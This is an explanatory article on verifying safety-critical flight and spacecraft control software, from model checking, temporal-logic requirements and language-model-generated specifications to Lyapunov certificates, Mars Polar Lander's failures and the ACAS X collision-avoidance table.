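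The model checker, QVTrace, had the most trouble with the autopilot model, which was the closest to a real flight control problem. The model simulates a complete propeller aircraft, including wind, and QVTrace could not translate it until the researchers removed the wind and replaced continuous quantities with step-by-step approximations. Such changes can alter the behaviour under test. For ten requirements of the two-tanks model, QVTrace could check only between about 90 and 260 steps, too few to reach some of the violations, which appeared around steps 500 and 1,000.

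Model checking found all six violations in the finite state machine, which hands control to the autopilot if a hazard arises and the pilot is not flying the aircraft. It took an average of 0.18 seconds per violation. Testing also found all six, but two of them turned up in only one of the 30 runs. If each run has a 1 in 30 chance of finding such a fault, another batch of 30 runs would have a 36% chance of missing it.

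The model checker was faster than testing wherever it worked. A proof took 0.63 seconds on average and a search run took 5.8 minutes, so 30 runs took nearly three hours. Nejati and colleagues therefore recommend trying the model checker first and testing whatever it cannot handle. The checker did well on logic and simple arithmetic, and badly on long time spans, exponential functions and a neural network with only two hidden layers. This pattern is easier to explain than the exact counts and more likely to last. The counts are a weak guide to other projects because they come from planted faults and a single 2019 tool.

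Wang and colleagues later converted nine of the models to C and checked them with a bounded model checker, using a language model to translate the requirements into assertions. The autopilot was left out again, this time because they could not find a software library it needed. Where their results disagreed with those of an existing NASA toolchain, they turned the counterexamples into test cases and ran the program to check the tools' results. They traced some of the toolchain's errors to wrongly connected models and numerical approximations.

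### Checking a whole family of environments

A drone's safety depends on its environment as well as its software, and testers usually try a finite set of environments. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues (2026) treat the features of the environment as unknowns in an SMT formula. They fix the drone's mission policy and set limits on the environment, such as the size of the airspace and the number of obstacles and no-fly zones. The model also tracks the drone's battery and altitude. The solver then searches for a permitted environment, and a flight through it, in which the drone reaches an emergency state and can no longer recover safely. If none exists, the policy is safe in every environment within the limits.

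The gap between a solver query and random sampling grows quickly with the number of arrangements. A hypothetical 20-by-20 grid has about 10.6 million ways to place three obstacles. If exactly one of them traps the drone, 10,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. All the tests would very probably pass, and the 3/n bound of 0.03% on the failure rate would still be correct. Ul Ain and colleagues' query would find the trap if the solver finishes.

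That guarantee holds only within the chosen limits, so it does not cover a fourth obstacle or effects that the model omits. The model also represents the drone's motion as discrete steps through a simplified space. A random simulation can include detailed aerodynamics and wind that would be too complex for a solver to handle, so each method covers cases that the other misses.

### What only hardware can show

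Every method so far examines software or a model. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the actual software on the flight computer while a simulator feeds it sensor signals and calculates how the vehicle would respond to its commands. This can expose a calculation that takes too long, a loose connection or a sensor value in the wrong units. A proof about the control law usually assumes that commands arrive on time. Timing is an early question for learned controllers. Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Can Artificial Intelligence steer a satellite?* (2025) describes a study of whether such a controller could steer a small satellite in real time.

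These tests still simulate the vehicle's physics, so only tests on the real vehicle can confirm that model. The InnoCube satellite turns by speeding up or slowing down three small reaction wheels. In flight, the wheels behaved in ways that were missing from the simulation used to train the controller. After being switched on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Near zero speed, the wheels sometimes failed to respond, and the speed readings could jump by more than 150 rpm.

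On 17 December 2025, the satellite made seven turns, taking 44 to 96 seconds each time to settle within 1° of the target. In simulations of the same turns, it took 14 to 38 seconds. A proof based on the simulation model could have correctly shown that every such turn settles within 40 seconds, but the real satellite exceeded that limit all seven times.

Before relying on a proof, engineers can use a detailed simulation to check the simpler models that formal verification uses. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) presents such a simulation for a quadrotor. The simulated room copies a 4 by 7 by 3 m laboratory at the University of Glasgow that has a motion-capture system for tracking real drones.

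Tests can also reveal flaws in the requirements. A docking controller might keep to the speed limit on every approach while firing thruster exhaust at the target spacecraft's solar panels. If the specification has no rule about exhaust, a formal checker will pass the controller, but an engineer watching a test might notice the problem.

### Simulation as the gate

Two recent missions used machine-generated plans or controllers without formal proof of safety, and both relied heavily on simulation to decide what to send.

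For the Perseverance drives of December 2025, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments and then revised it. NASA says the commands were checked in a virtual replica of the rover to ensure that they were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards. Engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images the model had used, and the drivers split the route more finely there. During the drive, the rover's own navigation system could steer around obstacles between waypoints.

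None of these steps proved that the rover could not get stuck, as the Spirit rover did in 2009 when it drove into a sand trap and never got out. Engineers verified 500,000 telemetry variables, but these are quantities within the simulated drives rather than separate drives, so they cannot be used as n in the 3/n bound. There were only two drives, which is too few for that approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 78% on the probability of failure. Confidence in the drives therefore has to come from the simulation, the human review, the onboard navigation and years of experience with the rover.

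The simulator used to train InnoCube's controller varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis and added sensor noise based on measurements in a vacuum chamber. But after launch, operators tightened the limits on the wheels and on how fast the satellite could turn. The first network to fly, on 30 October 2025, had trained with wheels that could reach 16,400 rpm, while in orbit the software capped them at 1,000 rpm on two axes and 500 rpm on the third. It still reached its target, in 114 seconds. The team then retrained the network with the new limits for later flights.

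A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored the satellite while the network was in control. If the satellite turned faster than 20° per second on any axis, or broke another limit, the program would switch the controller off. It never had to. In the two main sets of experiments, the retrained network completed all 13 turns to within 1°. Even if the turns had been independent, 13 successes would only put the failure probability below about 21%. The LeLaR team says formal verification, as a complement to the Safety Cage, needs more research.

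The team could accept this uncertainty because InnoCube is safe without active control. It has solar panels on all its long sides, so it generates enough power even while tumbling, and operators can restart it later. Shutting down control is not a safe option for a docking spacecraft. If the controller with the gain of 0.9 shut down one second into its approach, the deputy would coast into the target about 0.6 seconds later.

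## Turning a safety requirement into something a machine can check

Before a machine can check a safety requirement, someone has to write it as a formula, usually working from an English sentence. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), knowing which properties to specify is one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

### From English to signals

The requirement "after a sensor fault the autopilot shall disengage within two seconds unless the pilot has taken over" would be clear enough to a pilot, but each phrase leaves something unspecified.

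| Phrase | Open question | Choice made here |
|---|---|---|
| "a sensor fault" | Does time run from the failure, or from when the software notices it? | From when the monitoring software sets a fault flag |
| "disengage" | For how long? | At least one moment when the autopilot is off |
| "within two seconds" | Is exactly two seconds soon enough? | Yes |
| "unless the pilot has taken over" | By when, and must the pilot still be flying? | The pilot is flying at some moment between the fault and the deadline |

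These choices affect safety. If the monitor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a failed sensor, the autopilot can follow that sensor for 3.5 seconds and still meet the requirement. If that is too long, an engineer can measure the time from the failure itself, but the flight software cannot observe when the failure happens, so that time has to come from the vehicle model.

The formula then needs three yes-or-no signals: *fault*, *engaged* and *pilot*. If the software records them ten times a second, two seconds is 20 steps.

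### Always, eventually and a deadline

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few time operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Always" (G) means that something holds at every step from now on, "eventually" (F) means that it holds now or at some later step, and "next" (X) means that it holds at the following step. Basic LTL has no explicit time bounds, but metric versions add them, so F≤20 means "within 20 steps". *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) cites surveys that found LTL to be the most common logic for robot requirements.

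With these operators, the requirement becomes:

G( *fault starts* → F≤20 ( not *engaged* or *pilot* ) )

The arrow means "implies", and *fault starts* is true at a step where the flag is set and was not set one step earlier. The formula means that whenever a fault starts, at some point in the next 20 steps the autopilot is off or the pilot is flying.

A trace is a recording of the signals over time, and a program can evaluate the formula on it. In each trace below, the fault starts at 1.0 s and persists, and the pilot never takes over.

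| Trace | Autopilot off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | from 2.5 s onwards | satisfied |
| Late | from 3.2 s onwards | violated |
| Flicker | at 2.5 s only, for one step | satisfied |

The program finds the step where the fault starts and looks at the signals from 1.0 to 3.0 s. The prompt trace has the autopilot off in that window and the late trace does not. The flicker trace also passes, although the autopilot comes back on after a tenth of a second and goes on using the failed sensor. Nobody who wrote the English sentence meant to allow that. A second formula rules it out:

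G( ( *fault* and not *engaged* ) → X( not *engaged* or not *fault* ) )

Once the autopilot is off during a fault, it must stay off until the fault clears. The flicker trace violates this at 2.6 s.

The deadline also matters for testing. No recording could violate the original formula, which had no deadline, because the autopilot might still disengage after the recording ends.

LTL describes one run at a time, so it can require that the pilot does regain control, but not that the pilot always *could*. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express the second requirement because it covers the different ways a flight might continue. *Enhancing DO-178C Compliance in Safety-Critical Software* (Zrelli, 2025) presents a dataset of English requirements paired with CTL formulas, for training language models to translate the requirements into CTL.

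### Structured English

Few flight engineers write temporal logic, so NASA's Ames Research Center built the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). Its users write in a restricted English called FRETish, and the tool produces the formulas. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (2020), describe a sentence with six fields: scope, condition, component, "shall", timing and response. The autopilot requirement would read roughly like this:

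*if sensor_fault the autopilot shall within 2 seconds satisfy (disengaged | pilot_flying)*

The scope is empty, so the requirement applies at all times. The scope could instead limit it to a mode, such as "in roll hold mode". For timing, NASA training slides list "always", "never", "immediately", "until" and five other options.

The grammar settles some ambiguities by definition. A condition takes effect when it *becomes* true, the same reading as *fault starts* above. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", which is risky for a safety requirement because it sets no deadline.

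FRET's developers prepared a formula for every supported combination of scope, condition and timing, and the tool translates each sentence by filling the signal names into the matching formula. To test these formulas, a separate program generates traces, works out from the definition of FRETish whether each should pass, and compares the answer with the formula's result. FRET also draws the signals as editable timelines and re-evaluates the requirement after each change, so a user who tried the flicker trace would see it pass.

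The tool cannot check whether the sentence expresses what the engineer wanted. Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that developers on a NASA mission needed help at first with the finer meanings of the fields, but learned quickly because their requirements followed recurring patterns. Wang and colleagues note that people still have to rewrite the original English as FRETish and match each name to a variable in the software, and that some requirements, such as those that count events over time, do not fit the grammar.

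FRET has gained features since 2020. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes an optional field for probabilities and a realisability check, which tests whether any component could meet all its requirements at once. Suppose a second requirement is that the autopilot stay engaged below 60 m during an automatic landing. If a sensor fails at 50 m, more than two seconds before touchdown, and the pilot does nothing, no software can meet both requirements. The check can find that conflict before anyone writes or generates a controller.

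### Passing because nothing happened

The requirement "If a fault starts, the autopilot disengages" is true of every flight without a fault. A formula of this kind therefore passes vacuously if its trigger can never occur in the model, and the proof then gives no information about the software.

It is easy to write a vehicle model in which the fault flag can never be set. Suppose the monitor sets the flag when two airspeed sensors disagree, but the model gives both sensors the same value. The formula then holds for every controller, even one with its disengagement code deleted.

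To detect this, an engineer asks the checker to prove that a fault never starts: G( not *fault starts* ). If the proof succeeds, the original result was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run that contains a fault, and the engineer can check whether that fault is realistic.

A requirement can also pass because its response is always true in the model. For example, if the model wrongly holds *pilot* at "yes", the requirement passes whatever the autopilot does. To detect this, the engineer can make the formula stricter by deleting one alternative at a time and checking it again. If it still passes without "not *engaged*", then according to the model the pilot takes over after every fault, and the check never depended on the autopilot.

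The software on Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on arrival at Mars on 3 December 1999, was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no command arrived from Earth for a set time. According to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's review board, engineers had set the time to 24 hours. But the software restarted the count each time the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never going to stay awake for 24 hours. The timer therefore could not run out after landing, so the formula "always, if the timer runs out, switch receivers" would have passed.

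The formula needs a trigger from outside the software, such as "no command has arrived for 24 hours". A checker would then have found a run in which the receiver fails during descent and the lander never switches. It would also have found a second error that JPL identified in the same routine, which skipped the countdown until a first command arrived after landing, something a dead receiver could not deliver. The tests missed this because each one sent commands after landing to set up the receiver failure. The board did not blame the timer for the loss, since another command sequence would in some cases have switched receivers a few days later.

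### Formulas written by language models

Translating requirements by hand takes people who know both spacecraft control and logic. In *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate most of that work with language models. Their test case was software that turns a satellite towards the Sun when its attitude is unknown or abnormal. Its requirements document contains 79 requirements in 38 pages. A panel of experts wrote reference formulas for 76 of them and excluded the other three as summaries with nothing to check.

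In Ma and colleagues' system, AeroReq2LTL, the language model rewrites each requirement as a sentence in a fixed template, much like FRETish. Fixed rules, rather than the model, then turn the sentence into LTL. A data dictionary tells the model which variable each phrase refers to. Ma and colleagues built the dictionary from the documents of eight earlier software packages, with corrections by aerospace engineers, and updated it from the interface tables of the new package.

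With GPT-4o as the model, the methods compared as follows.

| Method | Correct formulas, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Direct request to the model | 27 |
| NL2LTL, an IBM tool | 37 |
| NL2SPEC, which builds the formula in stages | 46 |
| AeroReq2LTL | 67 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the data dictionary | 53 |
| AeroReq2LTL without the templates | 41 |

AeroReq2LTL got the other nine wrong and also produced formulas for the three requirements that should have had none. It got 64 right with DeepSeek-V3 and 59 with GPT-3.5. Even the oldest model, GPT-3.5, did far better with the dictionary and templates than GPT-4o did alone.

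The study appeared in 2026, but all three models were older: GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, GPT-4o from May 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, and it might not need a special dictionary if it could read the whole document, but the comparison does not test this. No model can work out from one sentence that the variable for sunlight is called flagSP.

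Without the dictionary, the model often chose a plausible but wrong variable, such as flagSPS instead of flagSP. Without the templates, most errors concerned time or conditions, with a precondition missing or a "next" left out or misplaced. A checker will accept such a formula because it is well formed.

One requirement concerns BeiDou, the Chinese satellite navigation system. If the signal is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the computer must switch immediately to the star tracker. AeroReq2LTL produced:

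G( ( subMode = INM and flagBD = FALSE and deTCount > 12.8 ) → flagSTS = TRUE )

NL2SPEC produced a formula of the form G( ( *a* and *b* ) → F *c* ), which omits the 12.8 seconds and sets no deadline for the switch. Software that waited an hour to switch would satisfy it. AeroReq2LTL's version is much better, but its trigger depends on deTCount, the software's own timer. If a bug kept resetting that timer, the formula would be vacuously true, as would the formula for the lander's receiver.

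Ma and colleagues then gave the 67 correct formulas to a tool that runs the software and checks the recorded traces, and 63 passed. They could leave out the nine wrong formulas because they had the experts' answers. A project that used the system to avoid writing formulas by hand would not have those answers, so someone would have to find the wrong formulas among the 79 the system produced.

### Assertions for flight-control code

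In their experiment on the Lockheed Martin benchmarks, Wang and colleagues had language models write C assertions for a bounded model checker instead of using temporal logic. An assertion is a line that states what must be true at that point in the program. It can use extra variables to count events or store earlier values, so it can express requirements that FRETish cannot.

The task set had 58 requirements for nine flight-control components, each 41 to 251 lines long. The main model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Wang and colleagues also tried a ChatGPT model, which they call both "4.0" and "4o1", and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that failed every task.

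Claude wrote usable assertions for all 58 requirements, and 46 of them (79%) were logically equivalent to properties that people had written by hand. ChatGPT's assertions had errors in 23 cases, often failing to compile. The model checker settled 27 of the requirements with Claude's assertions and 15 with ChatGPT's. The checker ran out of time on most of the requirements it did not settle with Claude's assertions, so better assertions would not have helped.

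Some of Claude's 12 mismatches were clear mistakes. In one component, it swapped two requirements, so each assertion tested the wrong one. Other mismatches are harder to call errors. Claude did not add the NASA team's assumption that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero, which is not in the document. In another component, Claude followed the document, which described a sensor fault as any difference between the input signals, while the code took a majority vote among three.

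Whether a violation matters can also depend on unstated assumptions. Using Claude's assertions, the checker found that a component meant to select the middle of three signals selects the wrong value when one signal is about 10²⁴, because rounding erases the other two. Whether that is a fault in practice depends on the sensors' range.

### When one model writes the program and its specification

Neither group let the model write the software it was checking. If it had, the same misreading could have entered both the program and the formula. Suppose a model takes "unless the pilot has taken over" to mean "unless the pilot has taken over at any time in this flight". It writes an autopilot that ignores sensor faults once the pilot has flown by hand, and a formula that permits this. The proof would succeed, even though the autopilot would ignore a sensor that failed an hour after the pilot flew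 the take-off and handed over control.

Suppose a model misreads one requirement in ten when writing programs and repeats each misreading in the formula that checks the program. Then 10% of the programs are wrong but pass. If someone else writes the formulas and independently misreads one requirement in ten, the program and formula are both wrong in only 1% of cases, and the program passes only if the two mistakes are compatible. In another 18% of cases exactly one of them is wrong, and many of those mistakes will make the check fail.

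A badly written sentence misleads different readers in the same way, so their misreadings are not independent. Two language models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli objected to assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and their objection applies here too.

Formalizing a requirement twice, independently, still helps because a solver can compare the two formulas and print a trace that satisfies one but not the other. An engineer then only has to decide whether the flight in that trace should be allowed. Ma and colleagues' experts did something similar without a solver. They each translated the requirements alone, then compared results and discussed the differences.

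People can review a structured sentence or a trace more easily than a formula. Wang and colleagues' system writes a readable intermediate version of each requirement, but then generates the assertions without pausing for human review. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this misses a chance to catch misunderstandings. Their model received the C code along with the requirement because it needed the variable names, but a model that sees the program first may describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

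A third remedy is to run the check on programs known to be bad. For the autopilot, an engineer could write one version that never disengages, one that takes three seconds to disengage, one that flickers and one that ignores faults after the pilot has flown. A specification that accepts any of them is too weak or vacuous. This takes little effort and no knowledge of logic, but it only reveals gaps that someone thought to look for.

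### Mars Polar Lander's touchdown logic

The JPL board concluded that the lander was probably lost because its software shut down the descent engines about 40 m above the ground. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes the evidence as compelling but notes that no flight data confirm it.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two touchdown readings in a row as a landing. It was supposed to act on such readings only below 40 m.

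The legs unfolded at about 1,500 m, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely report contact for a few hundredths of a second. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more produced two readings in a row, which made the software store "touchdown" for that leg. About a minute later, at 40 m, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The jolt had long passed, so it marked the sensors as healthy. But it never cleared the stored result, so it shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s. The engineers of the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault with one line that resets the stored value on every cycle.

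Taken literally, the software met its written requirements. They told it to generate the landing event "based on two consecutive reads indicating touchdown" from a good sensor, and it did. They did not specify when those readings had to occur. Two formulas bring out the difference:

- Always, if the engines shut down, a healthy sensor has *at some time* given two touchdown readings in a row.
- Always, if the engines shut down, a healthy sensor's *current and previous* readings both show touchdown.

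The faulty software satisfies the "at some time" version but violates the "current and previous" version, so checking the stricter formula would have exposed the fault.

The system requirements included this protection by barring the software from using the sensor data until the lander had descended to 12 m above the surface, a height later changed to 40 m. Engineers left this rule out when they copied the requirements into the software specification, and nobody tested it. A team that formalised only the software specification would also have missed it.

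Even with this sentence, a careless translation such as "The engines never shut down above 40 m" would have failed. The faulty software satisfies it, because it waits until 40 m to shut the engines down. The full requirement is that readings taken above 40 m must not affect the shutdown. Checking this requires comparing two runs with different readings, which ordinary LTL cannot express. The "current and previous" formula is a simpler way to catch this fault, and an engineer could plausibly have written it just by asking what "two consecutive reads" was for.

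That engineer would not have needed to know about the jolt, because a model checker that lets each sensor report anything at any time would have tried a brief false signal. A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals, but the team that reviewed the code two weeks later did not take them into account, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. The testers did simulate a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software handled it correctly. Model checking would still have passed the faulty software, even with the strict formula, if the modeller had assumed that the sensors report contact only on the ground.

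## Proving that a control law is safe for a model of the vehicle

The touchdown logic of Mars Polar Lander had a handful of signals that were either on or off, so a program could try every combination. A docking spacecraft can be at any distance and speed, so no program can check its states one at a time. A proof about its motion has to cover them all together, usually by showing that a vehicle that starts within a set of safe states never leaves it.

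### A safe set found by hand

The straight-line docking law with gains 0.2 and 0.8 is simple enough to prove safe with school algebra. Let d be the distance to the target and s the closing speed. The law commands an acceleration of 0.2d − 0.8s towards the target, and the thruster holds it for one second. One second later the state is:

next d = 0.9d − 0.6s

next s = 0.2d + 0.2s

Subtracting twice the second line from the first gives

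next d − 2(next s) = 0.5(d − 2s).

So if the closing speed is at most half the distance now, it will be at most half the distance at every later second. It also cannot become negative, because next s is a sum of nonnegative terms. The states in which s lies between zero and d/2 therefore form an invariant set. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s plus half the distance, so the closing speed in every state in the set is at least 0.2 m/s below the limit.

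Every start at rest is in this set, so a few lines of algebra cover all of them, whether from 1.2 m, 1.19 m or 50 m. If the first gain is raised to 0.9, the same subtraction gives −1.25d − s, which is negative for any approach, so the argument fails, as it should.

This set was easy to find because the problem has only two variables and convenient numbers. The full docking problem has four variables, and a computer searching for such a set needs a standard form to search in.

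### Lyapunov functions

The invariant set shows that the craft never exceeds its speed limit, but not that it reaches the target. A Lyapunov function can show both. It assigns every state a number V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves in much the same way.

For the law above, one such function is V = (2d − 3s)² + (d − 2s)². At rest 1.2 m away V is 7.2, and a second later it is 2.43. It falls from every other state too, because

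0.36V − next V = 0.11(d − 2s)²,

and a square is never negative. V therefore drops to 36% of its value or less each second. Since V never rises, the states with V no greater than some level c always form an invariant set. For a function of this kind the set is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid when there are more variables.

Engineers have long written such functions by hand. Pirayeshshirazinezhad and Fathi (2025), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for Robust Multi-Agent Robotic Systems*, do so for a proposed X-ray telescope made of two spacecraft flying 1 km apart. They argue on paper that the control error shrinks to a small neighbourhood of zero for any positive gains, then use simulated annealing and genetic algorithms to choose the gains. Such a proof covers a whole family of controllers, so it holds for any positive gains the optimizer picks. But it gives no figures for energy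 use or pointing error, which they assess by Monte Carlo simulation. A numerical guarantee, such as one on docking time, depends on the particular gains, so someone has to prove it again for each candidate.

### The docking certificate

Jain and colleagues prove guarantees of that second kind. The state z consists of the deputy's two position coordinates and two velocities, and the control law is u = Kz, where the matrix K holds the eight gains. The certificate is the function V(z) = zᵀPz, a weighted sum of the squares and pairwise products of the entries of z, with weights given by the matrix P. The checker first confirms that V(next z) ≤ ρV(z) for some ρ below 1, called the contraction.

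Next comes safety. In squared form, the condition that stands in for the speed limit is

h(z) = 0.04 + 0.25(x² + y²) − vx² − vy² ≥ 0,

and it has to hold wherever V ≤ c. To prove this, the checker looks for a number λ, zero or larger, such that h + λV is at least 0.04 for every z whatsoever, while λc is at most 0.04. Inside the ellipsoid V is at most c, so h is at least 0.04 − λc, which is not negative. This step, known as the S-procedure, turns a question about a region into the question of whether one quadratic expression is ever negative, and that has an exact test.

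Finally, every starting state must lie in the ellipsoid, which is hard to achieve together with the safety condition. If V is scaled so that c is 1, a craft at rest 1.2 m away must have V no greater than 1, so V can weight distance squared by at most 1/1.44, or about 0.69. A craft at the target moving faster than 0.2 m/s must have V above 1, so V must weight speed squared by at least 25. The weight on speed squared must therefore be at least 36 times the weight on distance squared, and V must still shrink at every step with those weights. Many control laws that dock well cannot meet all these conditions at once.

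### From contraction to a docking time

The docking time follows from one more number, α, chosen so that V(z) ≥ α‖z‖² for every state. Here ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of the four entries. After n steps from a start with V no greater than c,

α‖zₙ‖² ≤ V(zₙ) ≤ ρⁿV(z₀) ≤ ρⁿc.

The craft counts as docked once ‖z‖ is at most a tolerance r. The chain guarantees this once ρⁿc ≤ αr², so the docking-time bound is the smallest n that satisfies this inequality. Jain and colleagues set r to 0.02, which limits the miss distance to 2 cm and the remaining speed to 2 cm/s.

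If α = 1, c = 1 and ρ = 0.8, then ρⁿ has to fall to 0.0004. It is 0.000406 after 35 steps and 0.000325 after 36, so the bound is 36 steps, or 36 seconds at one step a second. With ρ = 0.9, the bound would be 75 steps.

In a typical certificate from the experiments, ρ is 0.7720 and the bound is 38 steps. If α and c were both 1, the same ρ would give a bound of 31. The other seven steps come from the shape of the ellipsoid, since the largest V among the starting states is roughly six or seven times α. Choosing a better P can therefore shorten the guaranteed time without changing the control law.

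The craft usually arrives sooner than the bound. For the straight-line law and its function V, the same formula gives 13 seconds from 1.2 m, and the craft gets within tolerance in 11. In Jain and colleagues' typical certificate, the simulated paths from the three mission starts also arrive before the bound. The bound for each start also applies to every state whose V is no larger than at that start, which simulations from three starts could not establish.

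### Exact arithmetic and the Lean proof

Each of the conditions above requires some quadratic expression never to be negative, and completing the square tests that. The hand-made function expands to 5d² − 16ds + 13s², which equals

5(d − 1.6s)² + 0.2s².

Both multipliers, 5 and 0.2, are positive, so V is positive everywhere except at the target. If either had been negative, V would have been negative in some state, and the check would have failed. With more variables there are more multipliers, but the procedure is the same.

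The second multiplier is 13 − 12.8 = 0.2. In harder cases this difference can be so small that rounding changes its sign, and the computer would then accept a false certificate. Jain and colleagues avoid this by storing the entries of K and P as fractions and computing with whole numbers throughout.

For the designs they cite, a program also writes out a Lean proof. The proof file contains the completed squares with their exact coefficients, so Lean only has to multiply them out and confirm that the two sides agree. The proof then uses the fact that squares are never negative, and extends the result from one step to all later ones by induction. A typical docking file has 19 theorems, including one or more showing that the craft obeys the speed limit at every future step, and that it is within tolerance after N steps and stays there.

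A correct proof can still be about the wrong equations. The coefficients in these files already combine the orbit, the time step and the gains, so the proof would not catch a mistake in combining them. Each docking and pursuit champion therefore has a companion proof that starts from the separate quantities and shows that they produce the same update. The companion proof shows that the certificate applies to the equations in the paper, but not that those equations describe a real spacecraft.

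### A target that manoeuvres

In the second problem, the target fires its own thrusters to try to escape. Simulation can only test particular escape strategies, and the evader might have a better one. The proof instead treats the evader's thrust as an unknown that can take any value up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction at every step.

V can no longer shrink to zero, because the evader keeps pushing the state away from the target. The checker instead confirms that V(next z) ≤ ρV(z) + δ for every permitted thrust, where δ allows for the worst single push. Over many steps, the pushes add at most δ + ρδ + ρ²δ + … = δ/(1 − ρ) to V. If ρ is 0.5, V eventually settles at or below 2δ. Dividing this bound by α and taking the square root gives a capture radius, the distance and speed within which the pursuer is eventually certain to hold the target.

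This argument holds however the evader chooses its actions. The evader may react to the pursuer's position, follow a plan made in advance or know the pursuer's control law. The best radius in the main comparison was 0.02857, or about 3 cm in position and 3 cm/s in velocity. The finite-time theorem is slightly weaker and guarantees entry into a region with 1.5 times the radius from a stated step onwards.

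Jain and colleagues also attacked a design with almost the same certified radius, over 5,003 simulated steps, and never got the evader beyond 0.0133. The true worst case lies between that and the certified radius, but neither the simulation nor the proof locates it more precisely. The certified radius also depends on the proof as well as the controller. When Jain and colleagues kept the same gains but replaced the certificate with a textbook one, the guaranteed radius grew to 0.045.

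However, the guarantee limits only the evader's thrust, not the pursuer's. In simulation, every final pursuit design commanded more than 0.2 m/s², the limit used in the docking re-checks, and the designs with the smallest radii peaked at around 0.9 m/s². None of the pursuit theorems would apply to a spacecraft with 0.2 m/s² thrusters.

Rotation is harder than either of these problems because a spacecraft's rotational dynamics are nonlinear and no continuous control law can bring it to the desired attitude from every starting attitude. A proof can therefore only cover a region. For one hand-tuned law, the certified region includes every attitude up to 126.9° from the target, if the craft starts at rest. The Lean proofs for this problem show that V decreases over any single step that starts in the region, but they do not include a theorem about whole trajectories.

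### A collision-avoidance table checked against proved regions

A spacecraft's control law can be a short formula, but some generated controllers are enormous tables. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for airliners. It issues advisories to climb, descend, not climb or not descend. An optimizer computed the table that determines these advisories from estimated probabilities of how aircraft climb, descend and turn. The optimization gave the highest priority to preventing near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and a lower priority to not disturbing pilots unnecessarily.

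Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, thought it infeasible to verify a table of this size entry by entry. Instead, for each piece of advice, they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision. They proved these regions safe without using the table, then compared the table with them.

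The region in which advice is safe follows from the slowest permitted response. An aircraft in level flight that is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until it reaches that rate. At the minimum acceleration, it takes about 5.6 seconds to climb 100 ft. If another aircraft is flying level at the same starting altitude and will not come within 500 ft horizontally during that time, the advice is safe. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the model includes downward acceleration of up to a third of gravity during the delay, and the time needed to get 100 ft above the starting altitude rises to about 17 seconds.

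The researchers described each region in two ways. The implicit version refers to every future moment and is easier to prove things about, while the explicit version is a list of inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the two versions are equivalent. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the ACAS X proof took on the order of hundreds of hours of human interaction, and a newer method derives the explicit version automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the safety proof from the implicit version to the explicit one.

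The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. With a three-second pilot delay, the advice at about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, was outside the safe region even though other advice would have been provably safe. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because they included points where no available advice met the proved conditions.

In one discrepancy, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 180 ft/s. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and the other is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. If both hold these rates, they pass about 1,000 ft apart vertically. The table's advisory is not to climb. The pilot's aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 ft, the other descends towards it, and 22 seconds later they pass 67 ft apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers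 began improving them.

Most of the discrepancies are less alarming, because the safe regions assume that the pilot follows the first advice forever, while ACAS X can correct itself a second later. When the researchers ran many of these cases on the full system, it often did correct itself. In a longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore defined a second kind of region and proved that later advice can still prevent a near collision from there. By this standard, the number of discrepancies fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining cases matter most, since even the strongest correction might come too late. In one of them, the table tells a pilot who is already descending at 2,000 ft/min to keep descending, while the other aircraft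 comes down faster from 300 ft above. The system can order a descent of at most 2,500 ft/min, which is too slow to escape, but an immediate climb would have worked.

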